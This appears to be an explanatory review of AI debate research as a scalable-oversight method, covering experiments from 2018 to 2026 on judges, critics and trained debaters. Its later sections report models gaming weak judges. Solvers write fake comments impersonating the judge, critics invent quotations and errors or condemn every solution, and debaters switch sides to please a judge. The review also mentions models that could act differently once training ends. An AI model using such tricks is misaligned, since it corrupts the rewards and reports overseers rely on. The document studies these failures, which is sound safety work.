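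| Images | College-level questions with pictures (MMMU) | Greater skill or knowledge |

Each question had two options. In the mathematics task, these were short computer programs, one of which produced the right number. For example, if Joy reads eight pages in 20 minutes, how many hours does she need for 120 pages? The answer is five, and a capable judge can work that out without help. For most multiple-choice datasets, the researchers picked the wrong option at random, so it was often less tempting than the ones Khan's team had chosen.

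Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the questions with images. Debates had three rounds, with speeches of up to 150 words, and both debaters wrote at the same time. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote four versions of each speech and picked the most persuasive.

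### Debate against consultancy and against no help

Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy on both the hidden-text and the closed tasks. The evidence for images is less clear. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy significantly worse on the one image task in their main text, but write in an appendix that the low p-values for debate against consultancy don't extend to that task. They also concede that consultancy with randomly assigned sides is probably a weak baseline.

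Direct question answering was a harder test. The table shows how each judge's accuracy with debate compared with its accuracy alone, without any hidden text:

| Judge | Hidden text | Closed | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

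The hidden-text column extends Khan's result to new models and two new datasets. Debate recovered some of the missing information, but every judge, including the weakest, did best when it could read the text itself.

Kenton and colleagues argue that the two middle judges are the most informative about closed tasks. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no gap in ability for debate to bridge. This leaves one small benefit and one result that could be chance. The five closed tasks had 640 questions in total, and with that many questions, a p-value of 0.037 probably means a gain of only a few percentage points. With four judges, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about one time in seven.

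A judge may therefore need to be weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them, much as Irving and Askell guessed in 2019. Model judges may also be poor substitutes for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which also relied on a capability gap, found that debate helped human judges but not the weaker models.

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic for two reasons. Developers train and test models mostly on answering questions directly, so judging a debate is less familiar, and a little training in judging might help. They also hadn't trained any debaters, which is what the 2018 proposal is about. Google DeepMind took up training in a 2026 study.

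### Sound arguments that the judge ignored

Kenton and colleagues read 24 closed-task debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic questions, which give a set of statements, such as "Fae is a cat", and ask what follows from them. In 11 of these, the judge had made a logical mistake, and often the honest debater had already pointed out the flaw in the opposing argument. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had won by choosing the interpretation that suited its answer. In two others, the dishonest debater had drawn the judge's attention to only part of the question.

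Better debaters might have prevented most of the errors in Khan's debates, where the honest side often chose poor quotations. In the logic debates, the judge usually saw the right argument but failed to use it. The sample is small and covers only the strongest judge, but it suggests why debaters' skill might matter less on closed tasks.

Changes to the procedure made little difference either. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and when debaters wrote one version of each speech instead of choosing from four. Showing the judge six worked examples had no consistent benefit. Asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict either had no effect or made it less accurate, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

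Kenton and colleagues call the results on rounds and sampling mildly negative signs for debate as a training method, since sampling stands in for training and a trained debater would use later rounds to attack its opponent's claims. But choosing from four speeches is even weaker selection than Khan's best-of-16, and untrained models may not know how to use an extra round. The results are therefore weak evidence about debaters that have learned from thousands of losses.

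### A smaller benefit from stronger debaters

Khan's most encouraging finding was that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues tested this with five debaters: the four models, plus a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that chose from four speeches. They sampled 512 match-ups, about 60 per dataset, and calculated Elo ratings from the results.

When the text was hidden from judges, they were more accurate with higher-rated debaters. On closed tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together and accuracy changed little. This is probably because a judge who can't see the text depends on the debaters for facts, while a judge who sees the whole problem can partly ignore them. Kenton and colleagues call the overall effect small and doubt that Khan's stronger trend on QuALITY carries over reliably to other tasks.

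All five debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, which fits the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In Khan's experiment, this advantage grew with the debater's skill. Kenton and colleagues found that it grew only slightly on tasks with hidden text and showed no clear trend on closed tasks. This growth matters more than the advantage itself because debate is meant to keep working as models improve.

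The test was limited, however. The match-ups consisted only of opening speeches, so the debaters could not rebut each other. The main judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was as capable as the best debater. The ratings may also be biased. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because they favored text from their own family of models.

### When the model chooses its side

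Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and open debate, in which the consultant or one of the debaters chooses its side, by reusing existing sessions. They looked up which answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly, then selected the consultancies in which it had defended that answer. For open debate, they labelled the debater with that answer as the protagonist, the one who chooses. Open debate has almost exactly the same overall accuracy as ordinary debate because the debates are the same.

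Judges in open consultancy accepted the consultant's choice about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they followed the protagonist less often, which made them slightly less accurate when the protagonist was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

The effect on training is easy to calculate. Suppose that the judge is right with probability *a* when the model has chosen the right answer, and with probability *b* when it has chosen the wrong one. The judge then accepts right answers at a rate of *a* and wrong answers at a rate of 1 − *b*, and the difference is

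*a* + *b* − 1

This difference is how much more often the model is rewarded when it is right than when it is wrong. A judge who accepts everything has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the difference is zero and the model would learn nothing about truth from training. That judge would still be 84% accurate on the closed tasks, because Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 84% of them. The difference is also zero if judges really accept right and wrong choices equally often, as in open consultancy.

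Overall accuracy gives a different ranking. On tasks with hidden text, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On closed and image tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, while weaker judges did better in open consultancy. A weak judge could often have done better still by trusting the consultant without reading its argument. In an online discussion, Kenton and colleagues defended scoring the judge's own verdict, because the consultant would receive that verdict as feedback in training. *Confirmation bias* mentions a similar proposal from 2025, which criticised consultancy with assigned sides as a benchmark and suggested measuring how strongly a method rewards truth over deception.

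The evidence for open debate's advantage comes from relatively few questions. At the reported rates, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the wrong answer on about 46 hidden-text questions, 102 closed questions and 37 questions with images. In consultancy, judges also caught fewer errors when the model had chosen the wrong answer itself than when the researchers had assigned it, presumably because the questions the model got wrong were harder.

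When the protagonist in this experiment picked the right answer, its opponent had to defend the wrong one, which gave the judge a reason to doubt the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose which answer to defend, even if they choose the same one. That would be a fairer comparison with open consultancy and closer to the game that Irving and colleagues originally proposed.

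### Do debaters argue better for what they believe?

As in Khan's experiment, debaters assigned the true answer may win partly because models argue poorly for answers they don't believe. María Victoria Carro and colleagues, most of them in Argentina, separated the effect of belief from the effect of truth by choosing questions with no agreed answer.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* began with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers put each question to four models five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's view stayed the same after the rewording. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged their debates.

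All four models had higher ratings when they defended what they believed, and consultants also won more often when they did. The researchers interpret this as support for the 2018 claim. But in debate, an average of about 85% of the judge's verdicts on a question went to the same side, whoever was arguing. If models trained in similar ways tend to share opinions, a debater defending its own belief is often defending the judge's belief too, and may win for that reason.

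A second test makes this explanation more plausible. GPT-5 compared arguments written by the same model for and against that model's own view, without knowing which was which. It generally rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI. A simpler explanation may be that the sincere arguments weren't better written and the judge just agreed with them. The experiment can't settle this because the researchers didn't measure the judge's own beliefs.

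They also let the models choose a side after reading a description of the judge, written to conflict with the model's view. One model that put duty above retribution, for instance, was told that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. Models often switched to the side that the judge seemed likely to prefer. They rarely switched when they had no description. (The real judge had instructions to be objective and played no such character.)

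This is a problem for open consultancy and open debate, which researchers can treat as honest only if a model picks the answer it thinks is right. A model may instead pick the answer the judge already favours, to improve its chance of winning. Having an opponent didn't reliably prevent this. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched to the judge's favoured answer more often in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models did so more often in debate.

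When debaters took turns instead of writing at the same time, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of six match-ups. This is compatible with Kenton and colleagues' earlier finding of no significant difference in accuracy between the two formats, because a preference for the second speaker helps the honest debater as often as it hurts it if that debater speaks second half the time.

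### A critic for code and logic puzzles

In May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, returned to tasks where the judge sees everything. It compared proposer-critic debate with open consultancy. In proposer-critic debate, one model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Neither copy has to defend an answer it would reject. In open consultancy, the proposer argues alone.

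The problems were hard to solve but easy to mark. They were 976 competitive programming problems, marked by running each program on test cases, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from example grids, applies it to a new grid, and must get every square right.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. F1 measures how well a judge identifies one class of answers, such as the incorrect ones:

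F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

When F1 is calculated for incorrect answers, a hit is an incorrect answer the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct answer it rejects, and a miss is an incorrect answer it accepts. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, weighting the two scores equally regardless of how many answers are in each class.

Suppose that 84 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all of them is 84% accurate, but its F1 is 91% for correct solutions and 0% for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 46%. A second judge accepts 74 of the correct solutions and rejects 10 of the 16 incorrect ones. It is also 84% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 73%. Unlike accuracy, macro-F1 penalizes the kind of uncritical agreement that Kenton and colleagues found in open consultancy.

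The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, along with the share of problems that each model could solve alone:

| Task | Debaters (solve rate) | Judge (solve rate) | Change from consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points (p < 0.001) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 points (p = 0.23) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points (p = 0.93) |
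| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points (p < 0.01) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points (p < 0.01) |

The critic helped in three pairings and had no effect in the other two. A simpler prompt cut the gain for the largest Qwen model from 14.0 points to 7.3.

Where debate helped, judges mainly got better at spotting wrong solutions. F1 for incorrect solutions rose by 21 to 25 points, compared with 4 to 7 for correct ones. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct ones they rejected barely changed. This improvement is more useful for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for a mistake. But some of the gain may come from undoing the proposer's influence, since hearing only from the proposer made judges more likely to accept its solution whether or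 not it was right.

### When a critic helps

A critic can be better than its judge at solving problems and still not help. Qwen3.5-35B was 13 percentage points better than its judge and didn't help, while Qwen3.5-122B was only 8.5 points better and helped a lot. Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks what it says rather than merely summarising it.

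They measured the first condition by comparing the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge who had seen only the problem and the proposed solution, and the second by reviewing transcripts to see how often judges checked claims. A good critic gives the judge something to check, such as an input that makes the program fail or a grid that contradicts the proposed rule.

In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions, within the margin of error. Once a critic joined the discussion, the share of cases in which the judges checked the work also fell by tens of percentage points, and they treated the critic's disagreement as one more opinion to report. Adding a critic can therefore make a weak judge less careful even if its score stays the same.

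The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish these conditions. Both conditions held in all three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, and two of the three were on logic puzzles, so general ability or the type of task could explain the pattern.

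Chance could also explain the result. A measure that ranked the pairings at random would put the three successful ones on top one time in ten. The researchers also considered the judge's general ability and the gap between the critic's skill at solving and at checking, and neither predicted the result. With three measures, the probability that at least one would fit by chance is roughly one in four. The transcripts make the explanation more believable than that probability suggests, because they show judges using the critics' evidence in one group and ignoring it in the other. A better test would be to predict the outcome for new pairings before running them.

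Two rounds of rebuttal speeches had no measurable effect on how well judges did, compared with showing them only the solution and the critic's opening position. In a preliminary trial, letting the judge ask questions made no significant difference either. The researchers suggest a shorter sequence of answer, critique and verdict for models not trained to debate.

This result matches Kenton's finding that one round was as good as three, but it fits poorly with the 2018 proposal, which relies on debaters answering each other. Nearly all the benefit to judges here came from a second opinion. Rebuttals might still matter in training, where a debater could learn which claims its opponent can refute, but this experiment didn't test that.

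### Letting the advisers change their minds

If most of debate's benefit comes from giving the judge a second opinion, the two advisers may not need to be opponents. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had them cooperate. Two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. Each then updates its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the final verdict. In the debate condition, the same models must defend their first answers for all five turns.

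The researchers used hard multiple-choice questions from three expert-level tests, and kept 620 on which exactly one of the two models was right. The judges in the main comparison were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B:

| What the judge has | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
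| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of advisers, judge and test, and eight of those differences were statistically significant. Debate averaged 49.2%, slightly below the 50% a judge would be expected to score by choosing at random between the two proposed answers, one of which was always right. Most of the improvement over 19.6% came from narrowing the options to two. Judges also did better on average with two consultants who never responded to each other than with two who debated.

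Which method worked better depended on the judge. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, added GPT-4 as a stronger judge, and ranked the judges on each test by how well they did without help. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Like Kenton's results with Gemma 7B, this suggests that debate is too difficult for a very weak judge.

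A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that the judge always accepts an agreed answer, and picks the right side of an unresolved dispute with probability *q*. Let *T* be the share of questions on which the advisers end up agreeing on the truth, and *F* the share on which they agree on the wrong answer. Debate then scores *q*, and disagreement resolution scores

*T* + (1 − *T* − *F*) × *q*

This is higher than *q* whenever *T* / (*T* + *F*) is greater than *q*, meaning that the advisers are right more often when they agree than the judge is when they debate. A judge who can only guess has a *q* of 50%, so the advisers will do better if more than half of their agreements are right. With a more accurate judge, that share has to be higher.

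The first assumption is close to what happened. The advisers reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of their 607 agreed answers, so it had almost no influence on the outcome. It was wrong on about 37% of questions, almost always because both advisers had settled on the wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted its partner's answer in 86% of its moves, including many in which it had started with the right answer. Accepting the answer of the more accurate adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6% on average, slightly more than disagreement resolution, although a real supervisor might not know which adviser was more accurate.

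Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are trying to find the truth, and say that a dishonest model would threaten both methods in similar ways. Debate should have some advantage against such a model, because an opponent can't give in and the judge always hears the other side. In disagreement resolution, a deceptive adviser only has to persuade its partner, and a judge who accepts nearly every agreement will approve the result. Jiang and colleagues didn't test deceptive advisers or train any of the models to win.

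## Training models to debate, 2023–2026

Most of the model debaters described so far were released models, helped by careful instructions or by selecting among several drafts. The 2018 proposal was to train models to debate. A debater argues thousands of times, the judge's verdict sets the reward, and each update makes the arguments that earned high rewards more likely. An argument earns the same reward whether it wins because it is sound or because the judge made a mistake, so a debater can learn to win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors, which researchers call judge hacking.

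Training is a harder test of debate than prompting because it can make a rare trick common. If a model uses a trick in one of every 10,000 arguments and each update raises the odds of the trick by 10%, the model will use it in half its arguments after about 97 updates.

Most of the earlier experiments took the judge's verdict as their result. In training, the verdict is used only to set the reward, and the developer keeps the trained model, so the 2026 studies measure how often that model's own answers are right.

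### The first trained debaters, 2023–2024

Anthropic's Ansh Radhakrishnan described an early attempt in a 2023 progress update. The debaters were versions of Claude 2, arguing about QuALITY passages that the judge couldn't see. Each wrote a single argument without reading its opponent's, because earlier Anthropic models had failed to engage with each other over several rounds. The reward was the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers, positive for the winner and negative for the loser. Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions, and tested it on 500 others:

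| Training step | Judge who reads the arguments | Judge who sees only the question and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Each version of the judge read debates from the whole range of debaters, so the 4.6-point gain came from better judging. The judge trained on the same questions without arguments didn't improve, which suggests that the other judge had learned something about evaluating arguments. Later versions of the debaters also beat earlier ones. But the experiment did not clearly show the hoped-for result, that judges would be more accurate when both debaters were stronger. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models of the time were not capable enough.

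Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael at NYU found the link in 2024 with a much smaller debater. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, they took a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and taught it to imitate transcripts from the NYU debates of 2023 and from Khan's experiments. It then improved through self-play on QuALITY questions:

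1. At each turn of a two-turn debate, the model writes two alternative speeches for the same side.
2. Each alternative continues to the end of the debate, where the judge states its confidence in each answer.
3. A speech's reward is the judge's average confidence in its side, over all the endings that follow from it.
4. Training makes the better speech more likely relative to the worse one.

The last step used a variant of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of outputs. The standard method records only which output was better. The NYU version also used the size of the difference, by setting the target probability of preferring speech 1 to speech 2 at

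1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two rewards. If one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the other 50%, the target is about 80%. If the figures are 51% and 50%, it is about 52%, so a tiny difference has little influence on training.

The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model that the team had fine-tuned on people's verdicts in earlier debates and consultancies. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time. The team kept the judge fixed while training the debaters.

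Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated transcripts (p < 0.000001, on 433 questions). Training rewarded the debaters only for winning, not for helping the judge find the truth. The gain is modest, but it is the first evidence that Khan's trend holds for debaters trained to win.

Training consultants in the same way did not visibly change the judge's accuracy, but it raised the rate at which the judge accepted the consultant's answer from 36% to about 50%. Since consultants defended the right answer half the time, the judge must have become roughly 14 percentage points more likely to believe them whether they were right or wrong.

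Training also changed how debaters and consultants used quotations. After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while consultants quoted 70% fewer, although the consultants' change was barely significant. In the trained consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quotations repeated ones from the first. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the arguments to an untrained GPT-4o, its ranking of the debaters had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's, but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. Consultants therefore seem to have partly learned what appealed to one particular judge, an early form of judge hacking.

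The debaters' replies to each other apparently added little. Averaged over training, judges were right 77% of the time in debate, 75% with two separate consultants and 68% with one. An opponent may still matter during training, because a repetitive or unsupported speech looks worse beside one with evidence.

### Imitating training with fifty solutions

Training runs are expensive, so a group of researchers at Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, looked for a cheaper way to predict what training would do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded the group, whose eight members work closely with the institute's alignment team (Draganov and Robertson, *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*, 2026).

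Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) used proposer-critic debate on programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each of 28 questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored how likely each solution was to be correct, given the arguments. Each question took about 52,500 calls to Claude and cost roughly $500.

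The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer drew *n* solutions at random and kept the one the judge liked best. If a solution has rank *r* among *N*, where *N* is the best, the chance of choosing it is

(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1, 18% when *n* is 10 and 33% when *n* is 20. With the ranking reversed, the same formula selects the critic's most damaging critiques. The researchers could therefore strengthen the proposer and the critic separately, which is hard to do in a real training run.

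On the programming problems, selecting solutions to please the judge raised their win rate and lowered their accuracy, an example of judge hacking. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Proofs were also the only task on which giving the proposer more time to think worked better than adding a debate.

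A critic selected for the damage it did was about as useful as an ordinary critic told to attack the solution. In a follow-up by one of the researchers, averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, but picking out the most damaging critique helped very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. The critic may therefore help mainly by making the judge's score less noisy.

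One of the group's own examples suggests why a critique that lowers the judge's confidence more isn't always better. A programming problem asked how many random steps, on average, a walker needs to visit every point of a branching path. The proposer guessed a formula. In the simplest case that shows the formula is wrong, the walker starts in the middle of three points in a row. The true average is 5 steps, but the formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave the average as 6, found no error, and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. A strong critique correctly rejected the formula but based this on an incorrect average of 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

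Arcadia Alignment says its results don't settle whether training the critic is useful. The sample is small, and estimates get noisier as selection becomes stronger. In training, a model can also learn a trick on some questions and use it on all the others. Choosing among samples for one question can't reproduce this important feature.

### A critic that condemned everything

A second 2026 project, part of the MATS mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, did train debaters. Jacob Pfau mentored both this project and the Arcadia study. His MATS profile page, *Jacob Pfau*, lists him as a research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and a PhD student at NYU.

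The MATS researchers used the open model Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems. The judge was usually Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. They compared two forms of proposer-critic debate with a trained version of open consultancy, in which the proposer is trained alone against the judge. They also trained a proposer with rewards from an answer key as an upper limit.

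With the weak judge, training with either version of debate produced more accurate solutions than training with open consultancy, but less accurate ones than training with the answer key. The methods' results were hard to tell apart when Qwen itself was the judge. This is only weak evidence that debate helps, because each method had only one training run and the team had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for consultancy.

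The critic's behaviour was easier to interpret. It learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found an error. In the longer format, where the critic spoke twice, it first said the solution seemed correct and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

The proposer's accuracy nevertheless kept rising. This was possible because the training compared several attempts at the same problem, so only the difference between their rewards mattered. In an invented example, the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to attack everything, the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge has become much worse at recognising correct solutions, but the advantage of being correct has fallen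 only from 30 percentage points to 25. If the critic persuaded the judge to reject everything, that advantage would disappear and the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

### Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment

Google DeepMind published a larger training study in August 2026. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. Several of the researchers had worked on the company's 2024 comparison of debate and consultancy. Each debate had four steps:

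1. The model, playing Alice, reasons privately and then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The same model, playing Bob, reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique of limited length.
3. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

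Bob also lost some reward for exceeding the word limit, which was 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. Training updated the shared model on both roles and left the judge unchanged. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The shared model started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge, so the judge supervised a stronger model for most of the run.

The baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the judge read Alice's solution with no critique. A third version replaced the judge with a program that compared Alice's answer with the correct one. The researchers used correct answers in training only for this version, to estimate what a perfect reward could achieve.

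They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TP* counts the correct answers that the judge accepts, *TN* the wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the wrong answers it accepts and *FN* the correct answers it rejects. Like macro-F1, the MCC falls when a judge starts accepting almost everything, even if accuracy barely changes. It also falls when a judge starts rejecting almost everything, as in this invented example with 75 correct answers and 25 wrong ones:

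| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any hacking | 65 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 80% | 0.47 |
| After Alice learns to fool it | 73 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 76% | 0.19 |
| After Bob learns to fool it | 20 of 75 | 2 of 25 | 43% | 0.20 |

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in MCC during training, which covers hacking by either player.

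### From solving problems to impersonating the judge

Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's MCC declined steadily. Alice learned to declare problems flawed, skip steps and write in an authoritative tone. The most successful trick was to write comments in the solution as if they came from the judge or Bob. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

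With Bob, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy reached a plateau instead of collapsing. Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but no longer impersonated anyone. Bob learned to point out skipped steps and to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Some of Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training. By the end it rarely conceded, because conceding lost reward.

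The plateau is useful because developers would use a judge like this on tasks that have no answer key. They could see the rewards rising but not the accuracy falling, so they wouldn't know when to stop. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than debate's higher peak:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic (RLAIF) | 72.63% | 71.74% |
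| Debate | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| Answer checker | 77.30% | 75.85% |

Debate's peak was 2.11 points above the RLAIF baseline, and the answer checker's was 4.67 points above it. Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap between a fallible judge and a perfect reward.

That percentage is very uncertain. Debate would have recovered 66% of the gap if the true peak with the answer checker were at the lower end of its interval, and 23% if debate's own peak were at the lower end of its interval. Only one run used the answer checker, while the other two results pool several runs. The three RLAIF runs differed only in their random seeds. Of the four debate runs, three had different word limits and the fourth had different instructions for Bob.

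The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats every answer as independent, although the model attempted the same questions repeatedly and its success depended mostly on how hard each question was. If the answers contained only a quarter as much information as independent answers would, the probability would fall to about 93%. Debate probably has a slightly higher peak, but seven training runs are too few to justify 99.87% confidence.

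Slower learning could also explain the plateau. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Alice therefore learned more slowly in debate, which could delay hacking even if Bob were useless. But this wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak or the absence of impersonation late in training. The researchers also matched earlier and later versions of the players against each other and found little further change after about 40% of training, so the debaters seem to have settled into stable strategies.

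Two simpler remedies failed. Having the judge compare two solutions and choose the better one led to faster hacking than the baseline. Requiring Alice to write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and led to a steeper decline afterward.

Reward hacking also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained with the answer checker did much worse on unseen problems, while the RLAIF model's rewards on unseen problems fell less. This is probably because a judge makes the same mistakes on every problem, whereas each problem needs somewhat different mathematics. A model could therefore learn to hack everywhere from a small number of problems on which hacking works.

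### Weaker judges and instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, too few to solve most of the problems. Without Bob, Alice hacked this judge almost immediately. A critique from Bob helped, and a rebuttal from Alice helped more. With both, Alice became nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate with the stronger judge. The rebuttal had made no difference with the stronger judge, which suggests that extra rounds are most useful when the judge can't work out the answer alone.

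In the debates, Bob made up quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Alice's rebuttals used the same style and accused Bob in return. Alice's solutions still improved, and the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal. This fits the MATS result, where a proposer also improved while the critic behaved badly.

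In another test, Alice was instructed to give a wrong answer. At first Alice obeyed, sometimes clumsily, and one solution included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But wrong answers earned less reward than right ones, and after about 20% of training Alice was ignoring the instruction. Peak accuracy was close to that of a model with normal instructions, with and without Bob.

The researchers also ran a version with the weak judge in which they instructed Bob to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Bob invented arithmetic errors throughout, and training didn't stop this. This made the judge's verdicts worse, but Alice's accuracy rose about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

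These results show that the reward can override an instruction, but they are weak evidence about models that have learned to deceive. Kenton and colleagues note this limit, calling the test relatively mild. A model that misleads people only because its prompt tells it to has no incentive to continue once honesty earns more reward, but a model with a stable goal of its own might answer correctly during training and behave differently afterwards.

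### What happened without the word limit

Debate worked in this experiment only because the researchers restricted the critic, Bob. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to accept longer critiques. Alice's accuracy then fell sharply. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default result of debate training with current models unless the rules restrict the players.

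A critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, especially to a judge who struggles with the subject. Length limits also address only one of the judge's weaknesses. The critic limited to 150 words was already using bold type and forceful language, and it sometimes dominated the debate.

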